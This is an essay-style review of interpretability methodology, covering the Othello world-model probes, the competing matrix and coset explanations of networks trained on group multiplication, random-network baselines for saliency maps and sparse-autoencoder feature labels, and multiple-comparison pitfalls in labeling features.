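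This is evidence about the choice of description, and only indirectly about familiarity. Li and colleagues defined the board state by color and noted that a program could easily compute it, but they did not say that experience of the game led them to this choice. Anyone who trained the same linear probe on the same black-and-white labels would have got the same poor result, even someone who had never heard of Othello. Nanda's success doesn't show that newcomers have an advantage either, because he also used a different method and already knew from the first paper that the network represented the board. Neither study compared people who knew the game with people who didn't.

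An analogy Wattenberg contributed to the 2023 paper shows how general the problem is. Suppose a network computing gravity has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. This is a nonlinear code for distance but a linear code for squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. Whether a code is linear therefore depends on which quantity the researcher looks for, and a failed linear probe rules out a linear code only for that quantity.

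### How complete the network's board is

Later work supports the mine-and-yours description. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well one could predict the board from who placed each disc, ignoring all flips. This shortcut was right for 80% of squares, while the linear black-and-white probe was right for only 74%, so that probe's score is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The linear mine-and-yours probe reached 99%, against 81% for the shortcut, so its score is much stronger evidence that the activations reflect the flips.

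The result also extends to other networks and rules. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, used variants of the game, including one in which players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them. Linear mine-and-yours probes worked on each variant. In networks trained on two variants at once, directions learned from one variant could alter predictions in the second almost as well as directions learned from the second itself.

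Researchers agree less on how much of the network's behavior the board representation explains. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the full board. This happened more often as the game went on, and the probes became less accurate near the end. The network may use shortcuts when few squares are empty, although changing the board directions in late positions still changed its predictions as expected.

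The account of individual neurons is also partial. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for short rules about the board, such as "this square is empty and that one is mine", that would predict each neuron's activation. Such rules explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Switching off the neurons that matched a certain pattern damaged predictions based on that pattern much more than other predictions. The effect was incomplete, so other mechanisms must contribute.

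Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, raise a more serious doubt. They trained their own networks on Othello and then gave each a small new task in which the answer, 0 or 1, depended only on the board. A network that used the board to learn the task should give the same answer for two games that had reached the same position. Their transformer scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, but a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71. The trained transformer also did worse at telling different positions apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. The networks tended to treat positions with the same legal moves as alike. The test only requires knowing whether two boards are the same, so switching between "black" and "mine" would not change the result.

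These findings are compatible with a probe accuracy of 99%, since a network can represent the board without relying on it to learn something new. Studies of other tasks also find gaps between what a network represents and what it does. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines a network trained on routes through New York City. The routes it generated had seemed to reflect an incoherent street map, but the study finds an accurate map in its activations and suggests that the route errors may come from how the network locates itself on that map. In chess, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports a limited causal connection between the board state a probe decodes and how the network plays.

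Even "mine, yours or empty" may not be the best description of the Othello code. This description gives each of the 64 squares its own three directions, 192 in all, and so treats the squares as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that learns one list of numbers for each square and one for each state, and combines the two. It matched the 99% accuracy of the linear probes with little more than half as many adjustable numbers. About 60% of the squares it placed closest together were neighbors on the board, far more than in two control analyses. The researchers do not claim that the network builds the board in this way. They also note that someone has to know beforehand what structure to look for, a limitation that applies to the earlier probes as well.

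## Group multiplication: two algorithms read from similar networks

Two teams examined nearly identical networks that had learned to multiply in a finite group, and reported different algorithms. Their reports differed even though the task seems to leave less room for guessing than Othello, where researchers knew the rules of the game but had to guess how a network would represent the board. For group multiplication, researchers can list every possible input with its correct answer, and mathematicians have studied the structure of the task for more than a century.

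### Permutations and their products

A group is a set of elements with an associative rule for combining any two of them. It includes an identity element, which changes nothing, and an inverse for each element, which undoes it. The group S₃ consists of the six ways to reorder three objects, which turn ABC into ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB or CBA. The product ab means "apply b, then a", and the order matters. Swapping the first two places and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB.

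Both teams worked mainly with S₅, the group of 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two of these reorderings, a and b, as arbitrary symbols and must predict their product ab. It trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs, and the researchers test it on the rest. At first it only memorizes the training pairs, and much later it begins to predict the test pairs correctly too.

The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron has a number L(a) for every possible first input and a number R(b) for every possible second input:

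activation = max(0, L(a) + R(b))

The network then scores each candidate answer c by taking a weighted sum of the activations, and it outputs the candidate with the highest score. Explaining the network requires stating what the activations and weights are and why they give the correct answer the highest score.

### An algorithm based on matrices

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) bases its explanation on representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Irreducible representations cannot be split into smaller ones, and S₃ has three of them. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every element. The sign representation assigns +1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. The standard representation uses the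 2×2 matrices that rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle.

In their account, the network turns a and b into matrices, multiplies these to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate by a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

score(c) = tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr(ρ(abc⁻¹))

If c is the correct answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity, whose matrix has the largest possible trace. This is easiest to see with the 3×3 matrices that record where each object goes, because their trace counts the objects left in place. The correct answer scores 3, an answer wrong by one swap scores 1, and an answer wrong by a rotation of all three scores 0.

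The evidence came from the scores, weights and neurons, and from removing parts of the network. In the main S₅ network, traces from the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The standard representation alone accounted for 93% of the variance in the input weights, compared with about 13% expected by chance. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the network's loss (its average error) from almost zero to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from treating all answers as equally likely. Removing the parts that depended on a or b alone made no difference.

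The evidence was weakest for the multiplication step. The sign representation, where each matrix is a single number, is the only one for which Chughtai and colleagues worked out how neurons multiply. In the neurons tied to the standard representation, ρ(ab) explained just 11.3% of the variance. The researchers recovered the matrices for ρ(ab) almost exactly from the activations, but they had first projected the activations onto the space these matrices span, which makes a close match much less surprising.

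### An algorithm based on cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, using the same architecture. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group, and cosets. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by the same element of the group gives a coset, and the cosets of a subgroup divide the group into sets of equal size. In S₃, the two permutations that leave object 1 in place 1 form a subgroup. Its cosets sort the six permutations into three pairs by where they move object 1. Multiplying from the other side sorts them by which object ends up in place 1.

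A neuron can use cosets to check where ab moves an object. Suppose that b moves object 1 to place m, and that a moves whatever is in place k to place 3. Then ab moves object 1 to place 3 exactly when k = m. Let L(a) be 1, 0 or −1 for k = 1, 2 or 3, and let R(b) be −1, 0 or 1 for m = 1, 2 or 3. The sums L(a) + R(b) are:

| | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| k = 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
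| k = 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The sum is zero exactly when ab moves object 1 to place 3. An active neuron therefore rules out every candidate for ab that makes this move. The neuron is also inactive when the sum is negative, but a second neuron with the signs reversed can cover those cases. With neurons for enough combinations of object and place, the network can find ab by elimination.

Stander and colleagues searched all the subgroups for the one that best fitted each neuron. More than 99.2% of neurons met their criterion for following cosets, and most of these hardly varied within a coset. Removing the neurons that failed the criterion left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. If the coset account was right, some changes to the networks should do harm and others should not. The researchers tested several, such as swapping L and R or reversing the signs of one or both, and the results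 fitted the account.

They argued that the earlier evidence was mostly consistent with cosets too, and apart from the sign representation, they found no evidence of matrix multiplication. The scores could still match the trace formula, as S₃ illustrates. The number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place equals the number that end up in the same place under ab as under c. Each object in the second group corresponds to one coset of the form "object i goes to place j" that contains both ab and c. A network that counted these shared cosets would therefore produce exactly the same scores as the trace of the 3×3 matrices.

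They could not explain, however, why each coset neuron used only one irreducible representation when most subgroups involve several.

### One neuron that fits both accounts

The simplest overlap concerns even and odd permutations. In S₃, the permutations that produce ABC, BCA and CAB are even, and they form a subgroup whose two cosets are the even and the odd permutations. Apart from a scaling factor, both papers describe the same neuron for this distinction in S₅, with sgn standing for +1 or −1:

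activation = max(0, sgn(a) − sgn(b))

| a | b | Activation | ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | 0 | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | 0 | Even |

Chughtai and colleagues treat the neuron as part of a multiplication of 1×1 matrices, since sgn(ab) = sgn(a)sgn(b). Stander and colleagues treat it as a coset detector. Both labels describe the same function, so the neuron's response to any input is equally likely under either one.

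For larger representations, a function can have one of the two properties, being constant on cosets or belonging to a single representation, without the other. The trace of the standard representation of S₃ is 2 for the identity, 0 for a swap and −1 for a rotation. It isn't constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element, because no other permutation shares the identity's value. A function that is 1 when object 1 goes to place 1 and 0 otherwise is constant on cosets but mixes two representations. Its average is 1/3, and that constant part belongs to the trivial representation. The neuron with values 1, 0 and −1 has both properties because its values average zero.

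### How the two accounts fit together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both properties in all the networks they examined. They explained this using what they call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation move onto one another. For the standard representation of S₃, the three corners of an equilateral triangle form such a set. L(a) is then the position of one corner along a fixed direction after a has moved the triangle. This value depends only on where the corner lands, so it is constant on cosets. It is also a weighted sum of matrix entries, so it belongs to a single representation. Wu and colleagues also proved that any function with both properties has this form.

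They also explained how the neurons work together, which neither earlier account had fully done. Chughtai and colleagues had not worked out how the max step multiplies larger matrices. Stander and colleagues had not specified which numbers to assign to the cosets, or exactly how the output weights should use them. In the new account, each pair of vectors in the ρ-set has one neuron, or several that add up to the same effect.

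For S₃, this would take nine neurons, one for each combination of object and place. With the values 1, 0 and −1 again, each neuron subtracts its full activation from the score of every candidate that moves its object to its place, and adds half its activation to the score of every other candidate. The nine contributions add up to 2 for the correct answer and to 0.5, 0.5, −1, −1 and −1 for the five wrong answers, whatever a and b are.

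The new account also explained why the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned the standard four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than the other four-dimensional one. The researchers had expected the choice between them to be arbitrary. The standard representation's smallest ρ-set has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons, while the other's has ten vectors and requires at least 100 neurons. Across all the representations of S₅, the ranking by ρ-set size matches the ranking by how often the networks learned them.

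### What the verification proves

The earlier experiments showed that the networks contained certain patterns and performed worse when these were removed. Chughtai and colleagues also proved that their algorithm gives the right answers in principle, and the loss fell by 70% when they replaced the neurons' activations with the matrix entries of ρ(ab). But neither team used its explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a trained network. Wu and colleagues did this with programs that use a network's weights and an explanation.

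Such a program first builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates the margin by which the idealized network scores the correct answer above the others, and the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. If the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right. Trying all 14,400 pairs would give the accuracy directly, so the aim is to reach a guarantee with less computation. The ρ-set explanation allows this because it predicts the same margin for every pair, so the program needs to run the idealized network only once.

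Wu and colleagues applied this method to 100 networks trained on S₅. Using the ρ-set explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to try every input pair. The average guarantee was only 50.4%, because the program could guarantee nothing for roughly half the networks. Many of those networks did not fit the explanation, for instance because they lacked some of the required pairs. They still had both properties that the earlier papers reported, so those properties alone do not establish which complete algorithm a network uses.

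The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. This doesn't show that the coset observations were wrong, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict.

The interventions used to test the coset account give similar results on networks where the account cannot apply, which is a more direct problem for it. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so its cosets cannot support the proposed algorithm. The table compares average accuracy with the S₅ results of Stander and colleagues.

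| Change to the network | S₅ | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange L and R | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of L only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use the absolute value instead of max(0, x) | 100% | 99.88% |

Stander and colleagues considered the last change especially telling because it reduced the loss, which the representation account did not predict. The loss also fell in the networks that add modulo 53. The ρ-set circuit explains this drop, because max(0, x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the halves of x cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Using |x| therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, so the network assigns a higher probability to correct answers. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it.

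### Expectation or inconclusive evidence

One reading of the dispute is that each team found the mathematics it expected. This is plausible for Chughtai and colleagues. They thank Sam Marks for the core idea of the algorithm and mention a conversation at a party that sparked the project. Their methods followed an earlier study of modular addition, which had found a special case of their algorithm. They also measured the weights by projecting them onto representations. This method can show which representations are present, but it gives no hint of cosets. In an appendix, they report that the inputs formed clusters matching cosets, a result that someone looking for cosets might have pursued. They were unsure whether it meant anything, because the subgroup changed from run to run and the plotting method was partly random.

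Expectation cannot explain the whole conclusion, though. The network's scores could have failed to match the traces, and the researchers reported that they had wrongly predicted which representations the network would learn.

The reading fits Stander and colleagues poorly, because they started from the published representation findings and still reached a different answer. They soon saw the same concentration on a few representations in their own networks, and noticed the cosets only after looking closely at the values that enter the max step. They wrote that "the circuits we found surprised us".

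The record better supports the rival reading, that the evidence did not single out one explanation, a general problem called nonidentifiability. Both patterns occur in the same neurons, each account can explain much of the other's evidence, and the main interventions do not distinguish cosets from a different algorithm. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, which opens with this dispute, calls both accounts "partially correct". Expectation may still have influenced which explanation Chughtai and colleagues considered first, and inconclusive tests then gave them little reason to look for another.

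The case is therefore mainly evidence that the tests were weak, and only indirect evidence that familiarity had an effect. All three teams knew the data completely, and nobody compared them with researchers who did not know group theory. Such researchers could hardly have proposed any of these algorithms. Wu and colleagues had the most prior knowledge, since they had read both earlier papers. They guessed one relation between the weights by analogy with modular addition, and one of them predicted the ρ-set structure. They then checked these guesses against the weights, and learned from the failed guarantees which networks they still did not understand.

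## Patterns found in untrained networks

The group-multiplication networks had learned their task, and the dispute was about how they performed it. A stricter test of an explanation is to repeat the analysis on a network that has learned nothing, with either random weights or the scrambled weights of a trained network. If the explanation still seems to fit, the fit must come from the inputs, the architecture, the method of analysis or the expectations of whoever reads the results.

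### Saliency maps on randomized image networks

In an early use of this random-network baseline, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) applied several saliency-map methods to a trained image classifier. They then replaced its weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. After 17 steps, none of the learned weights remained.

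A map that depends on what the network learned should change along the way. GradCAM maps changed, and so did plain gradient maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would alter the network's output. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, gave almost the same map throughout.

In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten digit, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant.

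The likely reason is that some methods respond to edges in the image. One example is a network that slides a single three-by-three filter over a picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine filter positions covering it give positive results. In a uniform area, either all nine do or none do, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, only some do, so the gradient changes and an outline appears, even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

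Other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. If a digit stands on a background of zero-valued pixels, the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, so every such map shows the digit's shape.

An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures very similar to some of the saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues warned that a person who interprets such edges as an explanation is "at risk of confirmation bias". Someone who knows that a photograph shows a bird expects the explanation to highlight the bird, and an outline of the bird satisfies that expectation. Adebayo and colleagues did not run an experiment with observers to test this.

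Later studies found that the baseline can mislead too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained two things and the network needed only one, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. Its example is Integrated Gradients, which fails if researchers look only at the size of each pixel's value but passes if they keep the plus and minus signs. Adebayo and colleagues had seen the same difference. With signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once, yet the bird remained recognizable to the eye.

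### Feature labels in randomized language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They compared five versions of each Pythia language model they used, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model.

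| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Random, as before training | Random, as before training |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
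| Noise control | New random noise each time a token occurs | Trained |

Each version had its own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens of web text. A language model labeled 100 features sampled from each SAE, then used each label to predict which tokens would activate that feature. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0.5 means no better than guessing.

In the largest model, scores for the trained version and the three randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of randomized models about as well as those of trained ones. The pattern held when the researchers used ten times as much training text or changed the dictionary size. One deliberately undersized SAE was clearly worse at reconstruction, but its labels scored about as well as the others'.

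Some of the features that Heap and colleagues printed for the largest model suggest how a randomized network can score so well.

| Version and layer | What the printed examples share | Label, in short | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, layer 16 | Numbers in street addresses | Numbers used as identifiers | 0.957 |
| Re-randomized, layer 16 | The word "record" | The word "record" | 0.969 |
| Re-randomized, layer 12 | The word "hand", mostly in "on the other hand" | Body parts or objects held in the hand | 0.917 |
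| Re-randomized, layer 12 | Words such as "undaunted" and "haunted" | The token "ol" inside words | 0.926 |
| Re-randomized, layer 16 | The word "blind" | Various nouns, often from medicine or commerce | 0.665 |
| Noise control, layer 12 | Nothing obvious | Punctuation and function words | 0.483 |

The re-randomized versions in the table kept their trained embeddings. The label "record" is correct, because the feature detects that word. The label for "hand" describes a meaning that most of the printed examples lack, but it still leads a scorer to the right word. The label "ol" doesn't match any of the five printed examples, so its high score is hard to explain. A label can therefore score high whether it is correct, is misleading or looks wrong.

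The clearest case of pareidolia comes from a model whose embeddings were random too. One feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the company name "Stark Raving Solutions". The labeler described it as nouns for people or entities that own something or have authority over it. These examples all share the string "Stark", but the labeler gave a more interesting pattern instead.

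### Where trained and random networks differed

Trained and randomized models did differ in how many different tokens activated a feature. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on the first token in the vocabulary, p₂ the share on the second, and so on. If all the activation falls on one token, the entropy H is zero. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomized ones. The rise fits the idea that later layers respond to more abstract properties of the text.

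In randomized models, features that responded to a wider range of tokens, and so had higher entropy, usually had worse labels. Trained models also had features that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their labels well, such as the one for numbers in addresses. The average label score alone hides this difference, because a randomized network can get a high average from word detectors, which are easy to describe. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, since the noise control had high entropy and no pattern.

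Trained networks had a clearer advantage in an earlier comparison. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer language model, which kept the individual numbers but destroyed their arrangement. An SAE for the scrambled model found many features for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Other features were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX documents or computer code, and the team could not make much sense of them. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. The team knew that the features they were judging came from a scrambled model, whereas the paper's comparison of features with neurons used a blinded annotator. They published the features so that readers could check.

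The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Heap and colleagues report that the automated scores of Bricken and colleagues also separated the random model from the trained one. In Heap and colleagues' own experiments, small randomized models scored relatively low, and the gap between randomized and trained models narrowed as the models grew. They suspect that larger SAEs have more specific features, which makes labels easier to score. They argue that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs learn anything extra from trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra.

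### How random networks pass on the structure of text

Text has real structure before any network processes it. Words recur, and any passage uses only a few of the many words available. A random network can preserve this, as a little algebra shows. Let z be a long list of numbers that is zero except for the few words or concepts present, and let the matrix D turn it into a shorter list of activations, x = Dz. A layer with random weights W then gives

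Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The random layer changes only the directions that represent the entries of the list z, not the list itself. An SAE breaks activations into a few active directions out of many, so it may find much the same features after the random layer as before it.

Real networks also include nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word embeddings through small random networks with such a step. The output was often easier to describe with a few active features than the input had been, so random networks may add some sparse structure of their own. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in large models.

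Not every label from a random network is an illusion. The label "record" is true of the input, and the feature does respond to that word, but the label doesn't show that the network learned anything about records. Adebayo and colleagues similarly acknowledge the role of architecture, since untrained image networks can already help with tasks such as removing noise from pictures.

The reply also suggests when the baseline should distinguish trained networks from random ones. In Othello, the state of a square depends on many earlier moves, and probes predicted it far better from a trained network than from an untrained one. Heap and colleagues cite a similar result for SAEs on chess networks. They point out that a useful chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, need not be rare in the way a particular word is rare in language.

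Bricken and colleagues also tried to separate the model's contribution from the data's by looking at how a feature affects the model's output. An SAE learns only from activations, with no information about how the rest of the network uses them. If a feature is active on DNA sequences and switching it off makes the model worse at predicting the letters that follow, the structure of the text alone cannot explain the result, because a random network cannot predict those letters in the first place.

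### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In these experiments the language model was random and the SAE learned normally. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead used trained language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, and left parts of the SAE random.

The first layer of an SAE is the encoder, and the second is the decoder, which holds the feature directions. One baseline fixed these directions at random values. Another let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. A third fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so training could change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

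The table gives results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as sentiment, and guessing would score 0.5. In causal editing, the researchers replace feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
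|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The labels scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose directions were near random. Guessing would score 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

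The second conclusion is better supported than the first. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Among the baselines, random directions did best on probing and nearly random ones did best on editing. Across several layers, models and types of SAE, the fully trained version did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. But the differences were often small. At layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the test barely distinguished them.

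The near-random directions are also less random than they sound. A direction d with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has almost no chance of pointing exactly along a given true feature. That is correct, but training can choose u, so the direction can still lean a good way toward the feature. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces u's share from 0.6 to about 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69, probing to 0.64 and editing to 0.68. The loss is modest, so the extra freedom explains only part of the result.

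The random encoder is the most relevant baseline for labels, because a label describes when a feature is active and the encoder determines that. The other two baselines have fully trained encoders, so it is less surprising that their features were easy to label. With a random encoder, about 30% of features still scored above 0.7. This is much weaker than 0.88, but it means that many arbitrary combinations of a trained network's activations can receive a plausible label.

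Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, with about 20 active at a time. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not an argument against using them.

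### The dead salmon and the number of candidate labels

Korznikov and colleagues explain the probing results partly by the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues retell a famous example of this problem, the neuroscience study behind the term "dead salmon". In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested a great many spots in its brain without correcting for their number, and found some whose signal appeared related to the task. If 10,000 spots contain only noise and each has a 0.1% chance of passing the test, about ten will pass.

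Someone labeling a feature faces a similar problem, except that the comparisons are between ideas. Suppose that a feature responds to nothing in particular, so its top-activating examples are in effect a random handful of passages. The labeler considers one candidate label after another. If each has a 5% chance of seeming to fit, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n labels fits is

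1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Candidate labels considered | Chance that at least one seems to fit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

The table is calculated from an assumed rate of 5%. Real candidates also overlap. "Contracts" and "legal text" will often fit the same passages, so the true probability is lower than the table shows. One way to estimate a realistic rate would be to use sets of randomly chosen sentences, like those in the BERT study.

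Still, the model shows how knowing a corpus well can make pareidolia more likely. A newcomer to a collection of court judgments might think of ten labels, such as "dates" or "legal terms". Someone who has read the collection for months knows its case types, procedural stages and stock phrases, and might think of fifty. With more labels to try, the expert is more likely to find one that seems to fit pure noise, even without favoring any hypothesis or judging any single label too generously.

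Analysts in the dead salmon fMRI study could count the spots they had tested. A labeler rejects most ideas within seconds and writes down only the one that seems to work, so the number tried is unknown. With 50 candidate labels, each test would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% to keep the overall rate near 5%, and few people could judge passages that strictly. It is easier to choose one label and then test it on new passages, because a label that fitted noise by luck has only a 5% chance of fitting again.

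Testing the label "record" on new passages would not expose the problem, because the pattern is in the text and the label would keep passing. Researchers need the random-network baseline to find out whether training produced the feature.

None of these studies compared people who knew the corpus with people who did not. Language models wrote the labels in the studies by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues, so the results are mainly evidence about the measurements. The link to familiarity is based only on the reasoning above. An experiment could test it by giving experts on the corpus and newcomers to it the same features from a random network.

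### Testing against random networks, and why that is not enough

Méloux and colleagues found apparent sentiment patterns in a completely randomized BERT. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The activations depended on the words in each sentence, and positive and negative reviews use different words, so the probe could predict sentiment even though the network had learned nothing about it.

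Their remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. The formula for the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so a finding passes the usual 5% threshold only if the trained network beats all 20.

They applied this test to three sets of probes. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The third set predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model. The random versions of this model kept their trained embeddings, which already contained some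 geographical information, but the trained model clearly outperformed them by its final layers. The sentiment result means that this probe was poor evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment, not that BERT ignores it.

Méloux and colleagues nevertheless call this kind of correction "a very low bar". They argue that the deeper problem is nonidentifiability, which also lay behind the dispute over group multiplication. An explanation is identifiable if no rival explanation predicts the same observations. In statistical terms, any two different parameter settings of a model, θ and θ′, must give different distributions of data. If they don't, no one can tell which is right by collecting more data of the same kind.

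This can happen in two ways. Several explanations may predict the same data, as "doctor" and "man" did for the Spanish translation neuron, or the network may have redundant routes to the same answer. If routes A and B are each sufficient, a circuit containing only one of them reproduces the behavior. Switching off A may change nothing, because B still produces the answer. A random network has neither route, so both circuits would easily beat that baseline, and the comparison would not show which circuit is the better explanation.

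Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state in advance which questions the explanation should answer, which alternatives they will compare it with and how they will measure its errors. They would also report how uncertain their choice of explanation is, instead of presenting only the best candidate. Méloux and colleagues offer this tentatively, and concede that identifiability is only an analogy in interpretability until researchers define their questions precisely enough to apply it. The proposal also doesn't replace simpler precautions, since correcting for multiple comparisons was enough to remove the false result in the salmon study.

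A program that counts positive and negative words would be a more demanding baseline for the sentiment probe than a random network. Sentences such as "not a bad film" would help distinguish the probe from the word counter, which would tend to get them wrong. Someone who has read many film reviews is well placed to write such sentences. Familiarity with the data can therefore help researchers test a label against simpler explanations, even though it also makes it too easy to find labels for noise.

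## Human labels, given openly and blind

A random-network baseline can show that a label doesn't depend on training, but not whether a person chose it because of what they already knew. Researchers can test for that by comparing labels from people who knew where each feature came from with judgments from people who didn't.

The largest public collection of hand-written feature labels accompanies *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025). The researchers looked for circuits of SAE features in two language models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, and labeled the features themselves. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalyzed 722 of these features and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, and 82% of features shared their label with at least one other. The table groups the 15 most common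 labels by subject.

| Subject of the label | Labels | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns, noun phrases or subjects | 5 | 193 |
| Singular nouns or subjects | 4 | 48 |
| Plural verbs | 3 | 41 |
| Singular verbs | 1 | 25 |
| "She" or "he" | 2 | 19 |

McCann's analysis covers 722 features, 24 fewer than the paper's totals imply. The paper gives 470 labeled features for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, or 747 in all, and mentions one duplicate, which leaves 746. The gap hardly affects the main finding. If the 24 missing features all had other labels, the share of "plural nouns" would fall from 14.0% to 13.5%.

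### Features selected for their response to number

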